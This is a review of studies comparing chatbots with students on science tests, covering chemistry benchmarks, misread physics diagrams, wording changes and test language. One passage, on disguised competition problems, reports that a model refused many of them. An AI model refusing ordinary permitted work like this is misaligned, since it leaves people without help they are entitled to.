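By late 2024 some models scored close to full marks on tests of this general kind. *Comparative evaluation of OpenAI O1 and human performance in higher order cognition* (Latif, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model with a reasoning mode, on the Test of Scientific Literacy Skills. The test has 28 multiple-choice questions on skills such as judging an argument, spotting a flaw in a study's design and interpreting basic statistics. The model averaged 99% over five attempts. In earlier studies, student groups had averaged between 33% and 85%, and university biology experts had averaged 91%.

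The model took only text, so the researchers described the graphs' axes, units, trends and values in words. Two of the test's nine skills are making and reading graphs, and the descriptions completed part of those tasks for the model. o1-preview missed only one item, in two of its five attempts, and that item asks which of four graphs fits a set of data.

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison between the same model, o1-preview, and chemists. Its benchmark, ChemBench, has 2,788 questions, and 19 people with chemistry training answered a subset of 236. Most of those who described their background were doctoral students. Although participants could search the web or use chemistry software on some questions, o1-preview scored almost twice as high as the best participant.

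The models' lead varied widely by topic. They did well in general chemistry and badly on toxicity and safety. They also did badly at predicting how many signals a molecule produces in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique for working out molecular structure. On these NMR questions, o1-preview was right 22% of the time, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the chemists saw a drawing of each molecule, while the models got it as a line of text.

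Newer reasoning models have narrowed this gap. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) tested models on 816 short-answer organic chemistry questions, mainly about understanding molecular structures. Models without a reasoning mode got 3% to 7% right. OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 got 50% to 57% right at their highest reasoning settings.

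Chatbots can also lose their advantage on harder chemistry questions. On SUPERChem, a Peking University benchmark, second-year chemistry students at the university scored 40.3% without books, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 38.5% at its high reasoning setting. Newer models may well have overtaken the students.

Ordinary school science is at the other end of the scale, and even small models now find it easy. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The benchmark has 2,228 questions written to match US science standards, each labeled in advance as recall, conceptual or applied. These are some of the high school results on the first attempt:

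| Model | Recall | Conceptual | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS 120b | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31b | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Granite 3.3 8b | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 83% | 75% | 75% |

The top three chatbots score close to the maximum and do about equally well on every type of question. The two weakest score 8 to 10 points lower on applied questions than on recall questions. This suggests another explanation for the NAEP result, which is that a chatbot can seem unaffected by how demanding the questions are simply because they are too easy for it.

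These scores probably overstate the models' ability. Another AI model wrote the questions, and a third graded the answers. Three AI judges checked each question before the test, and the researchers removed those the judges disagreed on, which are exactly the questions a chatbot might get wrong. A former science teacher reviewed a sample of 240 questions and found no errors in the answer key, but none of the questions included diagrams, graphs or data to interpret. No students took the test, so it can't show where chatbots do better than students.

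### Why chatbots might have the advantage

The most directly supported explanation is that textbook rules are very common in the text that models learn from. Mirza and colleagues found that models tended to do better on questions from undergraduate textbooks than on some sets that the researchers generated partly by computer from databases. Performance on chemical safety was low overall, yet on questions from the official question bank for a German certification exam, GPT-4 scored 71% and the chemists 3%. The models were weak on facts found mainly in specialized databases. Their success also didn't depend on how complex a molecule was, though one would expect it to if they were working from the molecule's structure. Mirza and colleagues suspect that the models rely on similarity to molecules in the training text.

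*Is AI Smarter than Chemistry Students?* (Mitchell, 2024) describes an undergraduate project by Robyn Scott in which chatbots beat chemistry students most clearly on recall and numerical calculation. The recall result fits the explanation that chatbots do better on familiar material. However, these comparisons don't test that explanation cleanly, because textbook questions differ from generated ones in more than familiarity. A model may also score highly because it has seen the question itself rather than because it knows the rule.

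Another possible explanation is working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind at once. A student who does item 16 mentally has to remember the last volume while working out the next concentration. A chatbot can write down each result and refer back to it at any later step. Zhai and colleagues favor this explanation, but they began by assuming that human working memory limits don't apply to chatbots, and their correlations are too weak to confirm the explanation.

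There is better evidence that writing out steps helps. Runcie and colleagues found that higher reasoning settings significantly improved performance on every task. The setting changes how much a model works through before answering, not what it learned in training, so familiarity with the text can't fully explain how well the models do. But written steps don't seem to explain the chatbots' success on item 16, because they typically returned only a numbered list of answers. They got the item right 92% of the time overall, so even if the newer models never missed it, the three older ones must have been right roughly 80% of the time or more.

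Chatbots may also avoid the distractors because they lack the everyday intuitions that make these wrong answers tempting. A person has seen metal rust away and salt vanish into water, while a language model has only read about it. Zeinfeld and colleagues note that the chatbots avoided distractors aimed at common misconceptions, which they find interesting because the training text probably includes students' wrong ideas too. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the experts name a misconception for item 12 and describe one for item 17, but the chatbots' lead is just as wide on item 16, where they name none. Earlier research on the broader question found that chatbots share students' misconceptions to some extent. A direct test would give both groups the same problem with and without the tempting option. If intuition is the cause, removing that option should help the students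 much more than the chatbots.

### The label "rule-governed reasoning"

Zeinfeld and colleagues describe the four items as tasks that favor "rule-governed reasoning and conceptual clarity". The experts chose this label after the results were known, and the paper gives no definition that someone else could use to decide whether a new question is rule-governed.

If "rule-governed" is used in the ordinary sense, that the answer follows from a law or procedure in the syllabus, the label does not predict where chatbots do better on the same test. Items 14 and 15 fit this definition, because they rest on Avogadro's law and on the standard method for converting gas volumes into moles and masses, but the chatbots got 46% and 37% on them, compared with 83% and 78% for the students. The experts attributed this to subtle wording and, for item 14, to a long chain of steps. But item 16 also has several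 dependent steps, and the chatbots did far better than the students on it. With four possible reasons (rules, pictures, wording and number of steps) and only eight items, it is easy to find a reason for each result afterwards.

Chatbots also fail some rule-based questions on other tests. Counting NMR signals follows a fixed rule, since hydrogen atoms in equivalent positions share a signal, but o1-preview mostly failed at it. Classical mechanics is also highly rule-governed, yet a single word in the question misled GPT-5.2 on an item that 87% of students got right. Tufino and colleagues found that it chose the wrong answer in 97% of runs.

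Latif and colleagues also credit o1-preview with a strength in "structured, rule-based inference", but only when discussing their results. They contrast this strength with a weakness in problem-solving, where the model scored 1 out of 5. That score comes from a questionnaire on which people rate how much they agree with statements, so it doesn't measure whether the model can solve a problem. On a test of algorithmic thinking in the same study, o1-preview got all 20 items right in each of five rounds.

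The studies that did label questions in advance used other categories. Specialists in the NAEP study coded each question's demand, ChemBench's annotators marked whether a question needs knowledge, reasoning, calculation or intuition, and Schroeder and colleagues separated recall from conceptual and applied questions. ChemBench's intuition questions are the closest to a set with no rules to apply. They show two molecules and ask which one a drug chemist would rather pursue, and the models often did no better than chance at matching the chemists' choices. This result fits the label, but the questions ask for a professional preference, and no students answered them.

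## Why do chatbots miss questions that depend on a picture?

Chatbots saw no pictures in many of the tests on which they beat students, such as the NAEP tasks and the scientific literacy test given to o1-preview. Scores usually fall when testers leave the pictures in. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the end-of-chapter problems from a standard university textbook. It solved 96% of the text-only problems and 79% of those that combined text with an image, so it failed about five times as often on the problems with an image.

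Questions with figures may also cover different topics or take more steps, so a gap like this doesn't prove that the images are the problem. In at least one case, though, the topic wasn't the reason. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared electrical engineering with computer engineering. The share of questions that depend on a figure was 2.6 times as high in electrical engineering, and the totals alone made the models look weak at that subject. On text-only questions, the difference between the two subjects essentially disappeared.

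A chatbot may miss a question with a figure because it misreads the drawing, reads it correctly but doesn't know what it is meant to convey, or understands it but reasons badly. These errors are hard to tell apart because they look the same on an answer sheet.

### How a picture reaches the model

A language model works with tokens, so other software first has to turn the picture into something similar. In a common design, the software resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels, for example, gives 1,024 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. A neural network called the image encoder then converts each square into a list of numbers. The language model receives the resulting image tokens together with the words of the question.

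A picture can lose detail before it reaches the language model. If the software shrinks a scanned exam page to half its width, a line two pixels thick becomes one pixel thick, and a small arrowhead or subscript may become illegible. The encoder also keeps some kinds of information better than others. Many encoders learned from pictures paired with captions, and a caption usually names the objects without giving the angles between them. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *HumanVQA* that models built to match pictures with captions tend to discard detail about how objects relate.

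*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that current models encode an image once, as a fixed sequence of tokens. They therefore can't look at a drawing again the way an unsure person would. While writing, a model can still give more weight to some image tokens than to others, but this can't recover a detail that the encoder left out. Once the model has written a wrong sentence about the picture, the rest of the answer tends to build on it.

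### Physics drawings that the chatbots hadn't seen before

Tufino and colleagues tried to find the stage at which chatbots' answers go wrong. They gave each chatbot the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory 30 times. Its 21 physics questions ask how motion looks from a moving or accelerating viewpoint, such as a boat or a falling box, and many have hand-drawn illustrations. The test wasn't public when the chatbots took it, so having seen the questions in training is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers compared the chatbots with 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento.

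In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers sent screenshots of the items to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash and collected 1,890 responses. The prompt asked the model to describe the picture, then work through the physics, then choose a letter. The researchers checked each of these stages separately:

- A visual error means that the written description of the picture is wrong.
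- A reasoning error means that the physics is wrong, whether or not the description is right.
- A coordination error means that the chosen letter doesn't follow from the model's own reasoning.

They checked the correct answers as well, because a model can reach the right letter from a wrong description. These are the results for four items on which at least one model did badly:

| Item | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
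|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| 15 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| 16 | 39% | 57% | 33% | 3% |
| 20 | 53% | 93% | 13% | 10% |
| Average of all 21 | 62% | 97% | 89% | 73% |

GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off and the Gemini models with theirs on, which accounts for much of the gap in the averages.

Gemini 3 Flash did better than the students on all 21 items. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the students on three items, and GPT-5.2 did worse on seven. So whether students do better on any picture questions depends on the model, even among models released within about a month of each other.

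When the Gemini models answered wrongly, they had nearly always misdescribed the picture. All 19 of Flash's wrong answers were visual errors. Gemini 3 Pro gave 72 wrong answers, all with a visual error, and only 8 of them also contained a physics mistake. GPT-5.2's 168 wrong answers had more varied causes. Visual errors were the main problem on items 2, 4, 15, 16 and 20, but 35 of the wrong answers came from three items where the main problem was physics or wording.

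### The drone and the boat

The clearest case is item 4, in which Roberto is sitting on a bridge when Alice passes by on a boat moving along the river at constant speed. At that moment, a drone leaves point P and flies at constant speed to point Q on the opposite bank. Is the drone's speed for Alice greater than, the same as or less than the speed Roberto measures, or is it impossible to determine?

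The drawing shows the drone flying straight across the river. If the drone's speed is *v* and the boat's is *u*, Alice sees the drone move across the river at *v* and fall behind her at *u*. She therefore measures its speed as √(*v*² + *u*²), which is always greater than *v*. For example, if *v* is 4 meters per second and *u* is 3, she measures 5 meters per second.

About 84% of the students answered this question correctly. GPT-5.2 answered "impossible to determine" in all 30 runs. Each time, it misread the drawing as showing the drone's path slanting along the river in the boat's direction, then applied the physics correctly to that misreading.

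The answer would be right if the drone's path slanted. Suppose the drone moved at 4 meters per second across the river and 3 along it, so that Roberto measured its speed as 5. If Alice's boat also moved along the river at 3, she would see only the drone's motion across the river and measure 4. If the boat moved at 8, the drone would fall behind her at 5 meters per second, and she would measure about 6.4. Without these speeds, nobody could tell whether Alice's measurement was higher or lower than Roberto's.

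Gemini 3 Pro chose the right answer in 40% of its runs, "impossible to determine" in another 40%, and "less" in the remaining 20%. The "less" answers came from the same misreading. In two thirds of them, the model also settled the question with a made-up claim that boats in physics problems are generally slower than flying drones.

More reasoning hardly helped. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 got item 4 right in only 4 of 30 runs, while its score on a pendulum item, where its errors had been in the physics, rose from 60% to 100%. This is what one would expect if the model had missed the direction of flight before it began reasoning. The text of the question doesn't give the direction, so a model has to get it from the drawing.

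The evidence is weakened by its reliance on what the models wrote about the pictures. Tufino and colleagues note that a visual error is a wrong description, not proof of what happened inside the model. They also give no figure for how well different coders agreed. And a wrong description doesn't always cause a wrong answer. On item 15, Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 runs but chose the right letter every time, because the misreading affected only one of the wrong options. For item 4, researchers could settle whether the misreading causes the wrong answer by adding the words "straight across the river" to the question and seeing whether GPT-5.2 gets it right.

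### Water on a slope

Items 15 and 16 show a container of liquid on a slope. Item 15 has no friction, so the surface of the liquid ends up parallel to the slope. In item 16, friction slows the container, so the surface lies somewhere between parallel to the slope and horizontal. If the slope has angle θ and the coefficient of friction is μ, the surface makes an angle of θ − arctan μ with the horizontal. On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.2, that angle is about 19 degrees.

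Item 16 was the only one that was hard for all three models, and the errors were again mainly visual. The test taker has to interpret a perspective drawing while also accounting for a change of viewpoint. But only 39% of the students got it right, and Flash did better than that, so it is not a good example of a question that is easy for people and hard for chatbots.

GPT-5.2 got item 16 right in only one of 30 runs, and that was by luck. It concluded that the water would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible, and then misread the options in a way that led it to the correct letter. A student who asked it to explain the answer would have received an explanation that made no sense.

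The researchers reran the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro. The score rose from 13% to 100% on item 20 and from 33% to 53% on item 16, but fell from 40% to 17% on item 4. The comparison is rough because they had to change some settings along with the model, but a new version clearly doesn't correct all of the old one's misreadings of drawings.

### What a chemistry diagram leaves out

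On two items in the chemistry test that Zeinfeld and colleagues used, the difficulty may lie in a convention. The chatbots trailed the students by 44 points on item 6 and scored 67% against the students' 97% on item 7. Both items are about solutions in water. According to the two chemistry experts, the items require test takers to interpret particle diagrams that leave things out, such as the solvent molecules, or to match the labels A to C with pictures of the particles and of the solution as a whole. The experts discuss the two items together, so it isn't clear which feature belongs to which item.

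The drawing leaves out the water because a salt solution of 1 mole per liter has roughly 55 water molecules for each pair of ions, and showing them all would hide the ions. Students have seen many such diagrams and know that the empty space between the ions stands for water. Anyone who took the drawing literally would see a few particles in empty space, which looks more like a gas.

The experts think that the students could draw on this experience and the chatbots couldn't. That is plausible, but the chatbots may equally well have failed to read a small label. They returned only lists of letters, without the kind of descriptions that Tufino and colleagues collected, so their answers don't show which explanation is right. Adding the sentence "Water molecules are not shown" to the question would help. If the scores then rose, the problem was the convention of leaving water molecules out of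 the drawing, and if they didn't change, the chatbots had more likely misread the drawing.

### The same problems with an image, a description or neither

Zhao and colleagues come closer to separating seeing from reasoning, because they changed the input. They chose 12 olympiad subquestions that depend on a figure, four each from physics, chemistry and biology, and gave them to 12 models in three forms. One form had the original image, one had a checked written description instead, and one had neither. Each model answered every form four times. These are the average scores:

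| Subject | With the image | With a description | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 78.8% | 81.6% | 55.5% |
| Chemistry | 53.7% | 48.7% | 17.7% |
| Biology | 85.8% | 85.0% | 76.5% |
| All | 72.8% | 71.7% | 49.9% |

Chatbots score about 23 points higher with the image than with no visual information. A description of the image helps nearly as much, and the one-point difference could easily be chance. If the models had often misread these images, they should have scored higher with an accurate description than with the image itself, and they didn't. Most of the marks they lost must therefore have come from errors in reasoning or in writing out the answer.

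This result and the drone result can both be right, even though they look like opposites. An olympiad problem usually takes a lot of work after the solver has understood the figure, so there are many other places to lose marks. Item 4 takes one step of physics, and the answer depends on one direction in a drawing. Misreading will matter most on questions like item 4, where students have little trouble with either the picture or the physics. Twelve subquestions are also a small sample, and an average over them can hide one or two figures that the models did misread.

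In chemistry, chatbots scored about 5 points higher with the image than with a description of it, though the uncertainty ranges from under 1 point to nearly 10. This may be because the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space is hard to put into words.

Chemistry also shows the widest gap between questions with and without visual content. Across all 13 olympiad exams, the models earned 63% of the marks on chemistry questions that depend on visual material and 83% on the others. In physics the figures were 78% and 80%. In four of the five chemistry exams, every model received the figures as text, so misread images can't explain the marks lost on those exams.

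The gap must therefore come largely from the kind of chemistry that needs figures. On stereochemistry, which deals with how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space, the models earned only 35% of the marks, compared with 78% on physical chemistry. In a typical failure, a model named the right type of reaction but attached the groups to the wrong positions, and lost the marks because the graders gave credit only for the exact structure. Molecular structure seems to be difficult for these models whether it is presented in an image or in words.

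Some evidence suggests that models can make good use of a diagram. *PhysElite* (2026) tested six models on olympiad physics problems that already included a schematic drawing. Adding a second diagram that showed the process raised all six models' answer scores, by 0.3 to 2.7 points. A written hint changed the scores by at most half a point and did not always raise them. The gains from the diagram were small, and it may simply have contained more useful information than the hint.

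### Exam pictures since GPT-4o

The method of sorting errors into visual, reasoning and coordination errors comes from Polverini and Gregorcic's 2024 study of ChatGPT on a test about motion graphs. According to Tufino and colleagues, Polverini, Gregorcic and others later used it to sort GPT-4o's errors on the electricity and magnetism test, where pictures were the model's weak point. Polverini and Gregorcic also found that a more expensive model didn't always do better on physics tests.

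Scores on exam questions with pictures rose quickly after that. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 473 multiple-choice questions with images from US chemistry olympiad papers set between 1999 and 2025. GPT-4o got 49% right, compared with about 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-5, released 15 months after GPT-4o, got 93%.

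The kind of picture still made some difference. GPT-5 correctly answered at least 97% of the questions with tables and a somewhat smaller share of those with molecular structures or laboratory apparatus. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.5% of the apparatus questions correctly in the local exams but only 77% in the national ones.

These exam papers have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Cui and colleagues didn't test for this directly, but they did test five of the models without the images. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 36 points lower on the local exams and 41 points lower on the national ones, which suggests that it wasn't just recalling answers from the wording. A very small open model, by contrast, did slightly better on the local exams without the images.

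The comparison with students is weaker. On the 2025 national exam, GPT-5 got 86% of the 16 image questions right, against an estimated 45% for the participants. The researchers derived this estimate from published cut-off scores and had no student answers to the individual questions, so most participants could have got some questions right that GPT-5 got wrong.

Models have similarly improved at reading circuit diagrams. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) began with 30 university physics questions, six of which had figures. The models could solve five of those six from the text alone. The sixth needed the circuit diagram, and 2024 models scored between 12% and 15% on it because they invented junctions or put resistors on the wrong branches.

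For a later round in November and December 2025, the researchers wrote 15 new questions that can't be solved without the diagram, including a new version of the circuit question. Gemini 3 Pro got full marks in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96% in quantum mechanics, where it had to read diagrams of particle interactions. ChatGPT-5.1 scored between 94% and 96% in each subject. The contrast with 2024 may be slightly overstated, because the paper at one point calls the first round "text-only", and the early models may not have received the circuit as an image. No students took the new questions.

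In one mechanics question, a diagram shows a force pushing horizontally on an object on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, which Donaldson and colleagues attribute to a pattern learned from text. This error is hard for a student to spot because everything after the first line is correct physics for the more familiar problem, in which the force is parallel to the slope.

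Gemini 3 Pro got the drone question wrong in 18 of 30 runs, only weeks after it got full marks on the circuit. A likely reason is that a circuit diagram uses standard symbols and the solver only needs to see what connects to what, whereas the river drawing is a sketch in which the solver has to judge a direction. If so, "questions with pictures" is too broad a category to help a teacher much in predicting where a chatbot will fail.

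### Pictures that make no difference

The five figures that the models did not need suggest a problem with many scores on image questions, which is that a test may print a picture next to a question whose wording already gives the answer. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes such items in tests of multimodal models. One shows the structure of an amino acid, but the question and its options already make one answer much more likely than the rest.

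On image questions from the Spanish exam for medical residents, two open models did about as well without the images as with them. According to *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 67.8% of the 171 image questions correctly with the right image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from another question. The second model, a medical version of the first, had similar results. The images changed between 13% and 20% of the answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better.

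Only the runs without the images show that a score of 68% on questions with images isn't evidence that these models can read medical images. Any result on picture questions is open to the same doubt if the testers didn't also try removing the pictures. This includes failures, since a chatbot may fail a question with a decorative picture for reasons unrelated to the picture.

### The newest models

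Recent models do extremely well on olympiad figures. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 out of 30 on the theory paper of the 2026 physics olympiad when it received the original pages as images. Three models that had only text descriptions got the same score.

For models released since the summer of 2026, the evidence comes from general tests of visual perception. These tests don't use school questions, and their results conflict on how well the models perceive images.

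Zhang and colleagues built a test called ActiveVision, with 85 items that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as following a tangled rope or counting closed loops. Three people averaged 96%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Switching GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest reasoning setting cost nearly a hundred times as much per item and gained only about 8 points. When the models had to trace a path, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. Letting them write and run their own image-processing code helped much more than extra reasoning, but the best model solved only half of the items that way.

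*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6%, with a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. It scored only 27.5% on counting. The researchers had removed questions that were easy for the models, so these scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary selection of images.

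Kang and colleagues drew their 960 questions from ten existing tests and found that how models compare with people depends partly on how the people are tested. Human accuracy was 67% when participants saw the image for less than a tenth of a second and got the question afterward, and 81% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Six of the 20 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, beat even the higher human score.

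School diagrams are mostly simpler than a tangled rope, and they have labels. But following one wire through a crowded circuit, following one arrow through a food web, and counting the squares under a curve are all small versions of the same task. Questions like these are a sensible way to check whether the newest models still fail on exam pictures that most students can read.

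## When does the wording of a question mislead a chatbot but not a student?

A question without a picture can still mislead a chatbot through its wording. The chemistry experts who explained the items flagged by Zeinfeld and colleagues wrote that two of them demand a feel for "linguistic nuance". That phrase can cover several different problems:

- A word has two technical meanings, and the chatbot picks the one the author didn't intend.
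- The answer depends on a condition that the question leaves unstated.
- The question contains irrelevant facts, or an unusual detail that changes a familiar problem.
- The question is in a language that the chatbot handles badly.

### A word with two technical meanings

The clearest case is item 1 of the relativity test that Tufino and colleagues gave to three chatbots. The Italian original used the phrase "solidale al corpo", which means rigidly attached to the body, and the English translation used "comoving". GPT-5.2 got the translated version wrong in 97% of runs, although 87% of the students got the item right. When the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", GPT-5.2 got it right in 80% of runs. Both Gemini models were right every time with either word.

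Tufino and colleagues think that GPT-5.2 took "comoving" in a specialized sense found in some treatments of special relativity, where a comoving frame of reference moves at constant velocity and matches an accelerating body's velocity only for an instant. When a car brakes, a frame attached to it slows down too, so the car stays at rest in that frame. A comoving frame in the specialized sense keeps the speed the car had at one moment, so an instant later the car is moving backward in it. A chatbot that uses this sense can therefore choose the wrong option even if its physics is correct.

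This is strong evidence that the word caused the errors, because the researchers changed nothing else and a jump from 1 to 24 correct runs out of 30 can't plausibly be chance. With "comoving", GPT-5.2 would have averaged about 70% on the whole test instead of the published 73%.

This is weaker evidence that students would cope better with the word "comoving". The students were at an Italian university, so they presumably took the Italian version and never saw the word. GPT-5.2 also had its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, it answered the "attached" version correctly in 93% to 97% of runs, but the researchers don't report any runs of the "comoving" version with reasoning on.

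### Conditions that the reader has to supply

The chatbots trailed the students by about 40 points on the two chemistry items, 14 and 15. Zeinfeld and colleagues describe what the experts found difficult about the wording of these items.

Item 15 states that "the volumes were measured under the same conditions". The solver has to recognize that the ratio of volumes therefore equals the ratio of moles, because equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules (Avogadro's law). If 2 liters of hydrogen react with 1 liter of oxygen under the same conditions, the mole ratio is also 2 to 1. If the oxygen were at twice the pressure, its liter would contain twice as many moles, and the ratio would be 1 to 1.

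Item 14 gives the volume of 1 mole of gas as 25 liters, and the solver has to apply this only to the gases in the reaction. For example, burning 1 mole of methane produces 1 mole of carbon dioxide, which takes up 25 liters, and 2 moles of water. If the water is liquid, it takes up only about 36 milliliters, but someone who treated it as a gas would calculate its volume as 50 liters.

The experts' explanation is possible but weakly supported. They worked backward from the results, and both items also require calculations, which could explain the errors equally well. "Under the same conditions" is a stock phrase in school chemistry, so it probably appears many times in the training data of a model trained on textbooks. Zeinfeld and colleagues didn't rerun the items with the conditions spelled out.

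In *ChemPro*, Baranwal and Vyas (2026) found that models scored 13 points lower on average on Indian entrance exam questions than on textbook questions from the same syllabus. They attribute the drop to "articulation complexity", by which they mean chained steps, unit conversions and combined concepts rather than difficult wording, so the result isn't evidence about language.

Students also miss unstated conditions. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, students often turn the numbers and keywords in a problem directly into an equation, and fail when the answer depends on the real situation. For example, four 2.5-meter planks can be cut into only eight 1-meter planks, but dividing the total length by 1 meter gives ten.

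### Rewording the same question

A more systematic way to study wording is to rewrite many questions without changing their answers. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three public tests. One AI model reworded them, for example by making them more polite or adding a story about an artist, and another discarded versions whose answers had changed, leaving about 20 rewordings per problem. Eight fairly small open-weight models then answered all the versions.

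These are some of the results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Model | Original right | Every version right | At least one version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 38% | 99% |
| Phi-4 | 93% | 38% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 3% | 91% |

The middle column is less alarming than it looks because it depends heavily on the number of versions. A model with an independent 95% chance on each of 21 versions would get all of them right only 34% of the time. Phi-4's 38% therefore doesn't mean that a typical rewording makes it fail on most problems. Having many versions also raises the scores in the last column, because a weak model gets many chances to be right once.

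Some rewordings may also have changed the problem. One original gives the thicknesses of four books, partly by comparison with each other, and asks for the total. A reworded version begins, "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?", which turns a given fact into a question. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which may have been right, judging by the printed part of that version. Thakur and colleagues didn't check the AI validator against human judgment. On average, the models got the original right but at least one rewording wrong on 46% of problems. This fell to 34–36% when the researchers used other AI models to write, check and grade the versions.

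A single small change usually has much less effect. In *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for altering test questions, realistic typing errors lowered accuracy on 1,172 school science questions by an average of 2.3 points, repeated letters by 1.9, easily confused words by 0.9 and extra spaces by 0.3. In *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025), minor changes to physics questions, such as "the speed increases" for "the speed will increase", mostly made little difference. The results that varied more came from smaller models.

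Leading models can also handle far stranger text. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised problems from a US mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word or writing the text around the edge of a rectangle. They told the models how to decode each one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy, but Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the disguised problems. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. No teacher would write a question like this, but a model that can decode reversed text and solve the problem seems unlikely to fail because of a polite phrase.

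Other changes to questions still lead chatbots to wrong answers. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, report that they can generate variants of olympiad problems that systematically mislead several models, including GPT-5.2. However, their templates can also change the numbers in a problem, such as the side lengths of a triangle, so these failures may not be caused by wording. In *ABench-Physics* (2025), changing only the constants in physics problems lowered accuracy by 22.5% on average.

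### Irrelevant facts and altered puzzles

*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of altered mathematics problems in Bangla, includes a simple example of an irrelevant fact. In the original problem, a shirt takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as many bolts of white fiber, for a total of 3 bolts. The altered version adds the price of a bolt and a discount, but the question is still how many bolts the shirt takes.

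Adding irrelevant facts to a problem can lower chatbots' scores considerably. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% in accuracy on problems for grades 6 to 8 when the researchers added two such facts. Both models changed their reasoning to fit the added details. In *DAGGER* (2026), a small model without a reasoning mode fell from 54% to 13% on one set of problems. Reasoning models fell by 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as the standard models. The most harmful facts were about related people or things, as when a question about one child's apples also gives the number her brother has.

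*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines attention in one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to weight earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The model gave much more weight to the irrelevant text in simple arithmetic problems it got wrong than in those it got right. This correlation fits the idea that irrelevant text misleads the model, but it does not show that the text caused the errors.

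None of these results shows that chatbots are worse than students at ignoring irrelevant facts. According to the review of word problems, picking out the relevant information is one of the things students struggle with most. A 20% loss for a chatbot is a weakness relative to students only if students lose less on the same altered problems. Testing that requires giving students both the original and altered versions.

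*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models and compares them with people. It uses 136 easy questions and three close variants of each, for example with different names or reordered clauses. Each model attempted every version four times, and a question and its variants counted as reliably solved only if all 16 answers were right. The top nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, reliably solved 83% to 97% of the text-only groups and 64% to 89% of the groups with images.

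An AI judge estimated that in about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition had changed. GPT-4o made a similar error with the horizontal push on a slope. Teachers can easily write such questions by changing one condition in a standard problem, though a student who has memorized the standard solution may make the same mistake.

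People also made such errors in this study. Three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. On the 315 questions the researchers first considered, people were right 76% of the time in mathematics, 77% in reasoning and language, and 84% on pictures. On the final set, the models showed the opposite pattern, with 98% in mathematics and 83% on pictures. This suggests that pictures are more of a relative weakness for these models than text is. However, the human participants weren't described as students, and they answered only the original questions, not the variants. The researchers had also chosen questions that at least one model got wrong.

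### The language of the test

The broadest comparison of languages in physics used GPT-4o, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave the model screenshots of 54 concept inventories, which together covered 35 languages. The model answered each item three times.

On the Force Concept Inventory, GPT-4o scored 74% in Portuguese and Polish, but 22% in Tamil and 20% in Punjabi. Guessing would give 20%. Scores were highest in English on 27 of the 36 inventories available in both English and another language. On one quantum mechanics survey, however, scores stayed between 78% and 86% in all the available languages.

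An item's difficulty for GPT-4o mostly carried over from English to other languages:

| Correct answers in English, out of three | Correct in other languages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 82% |

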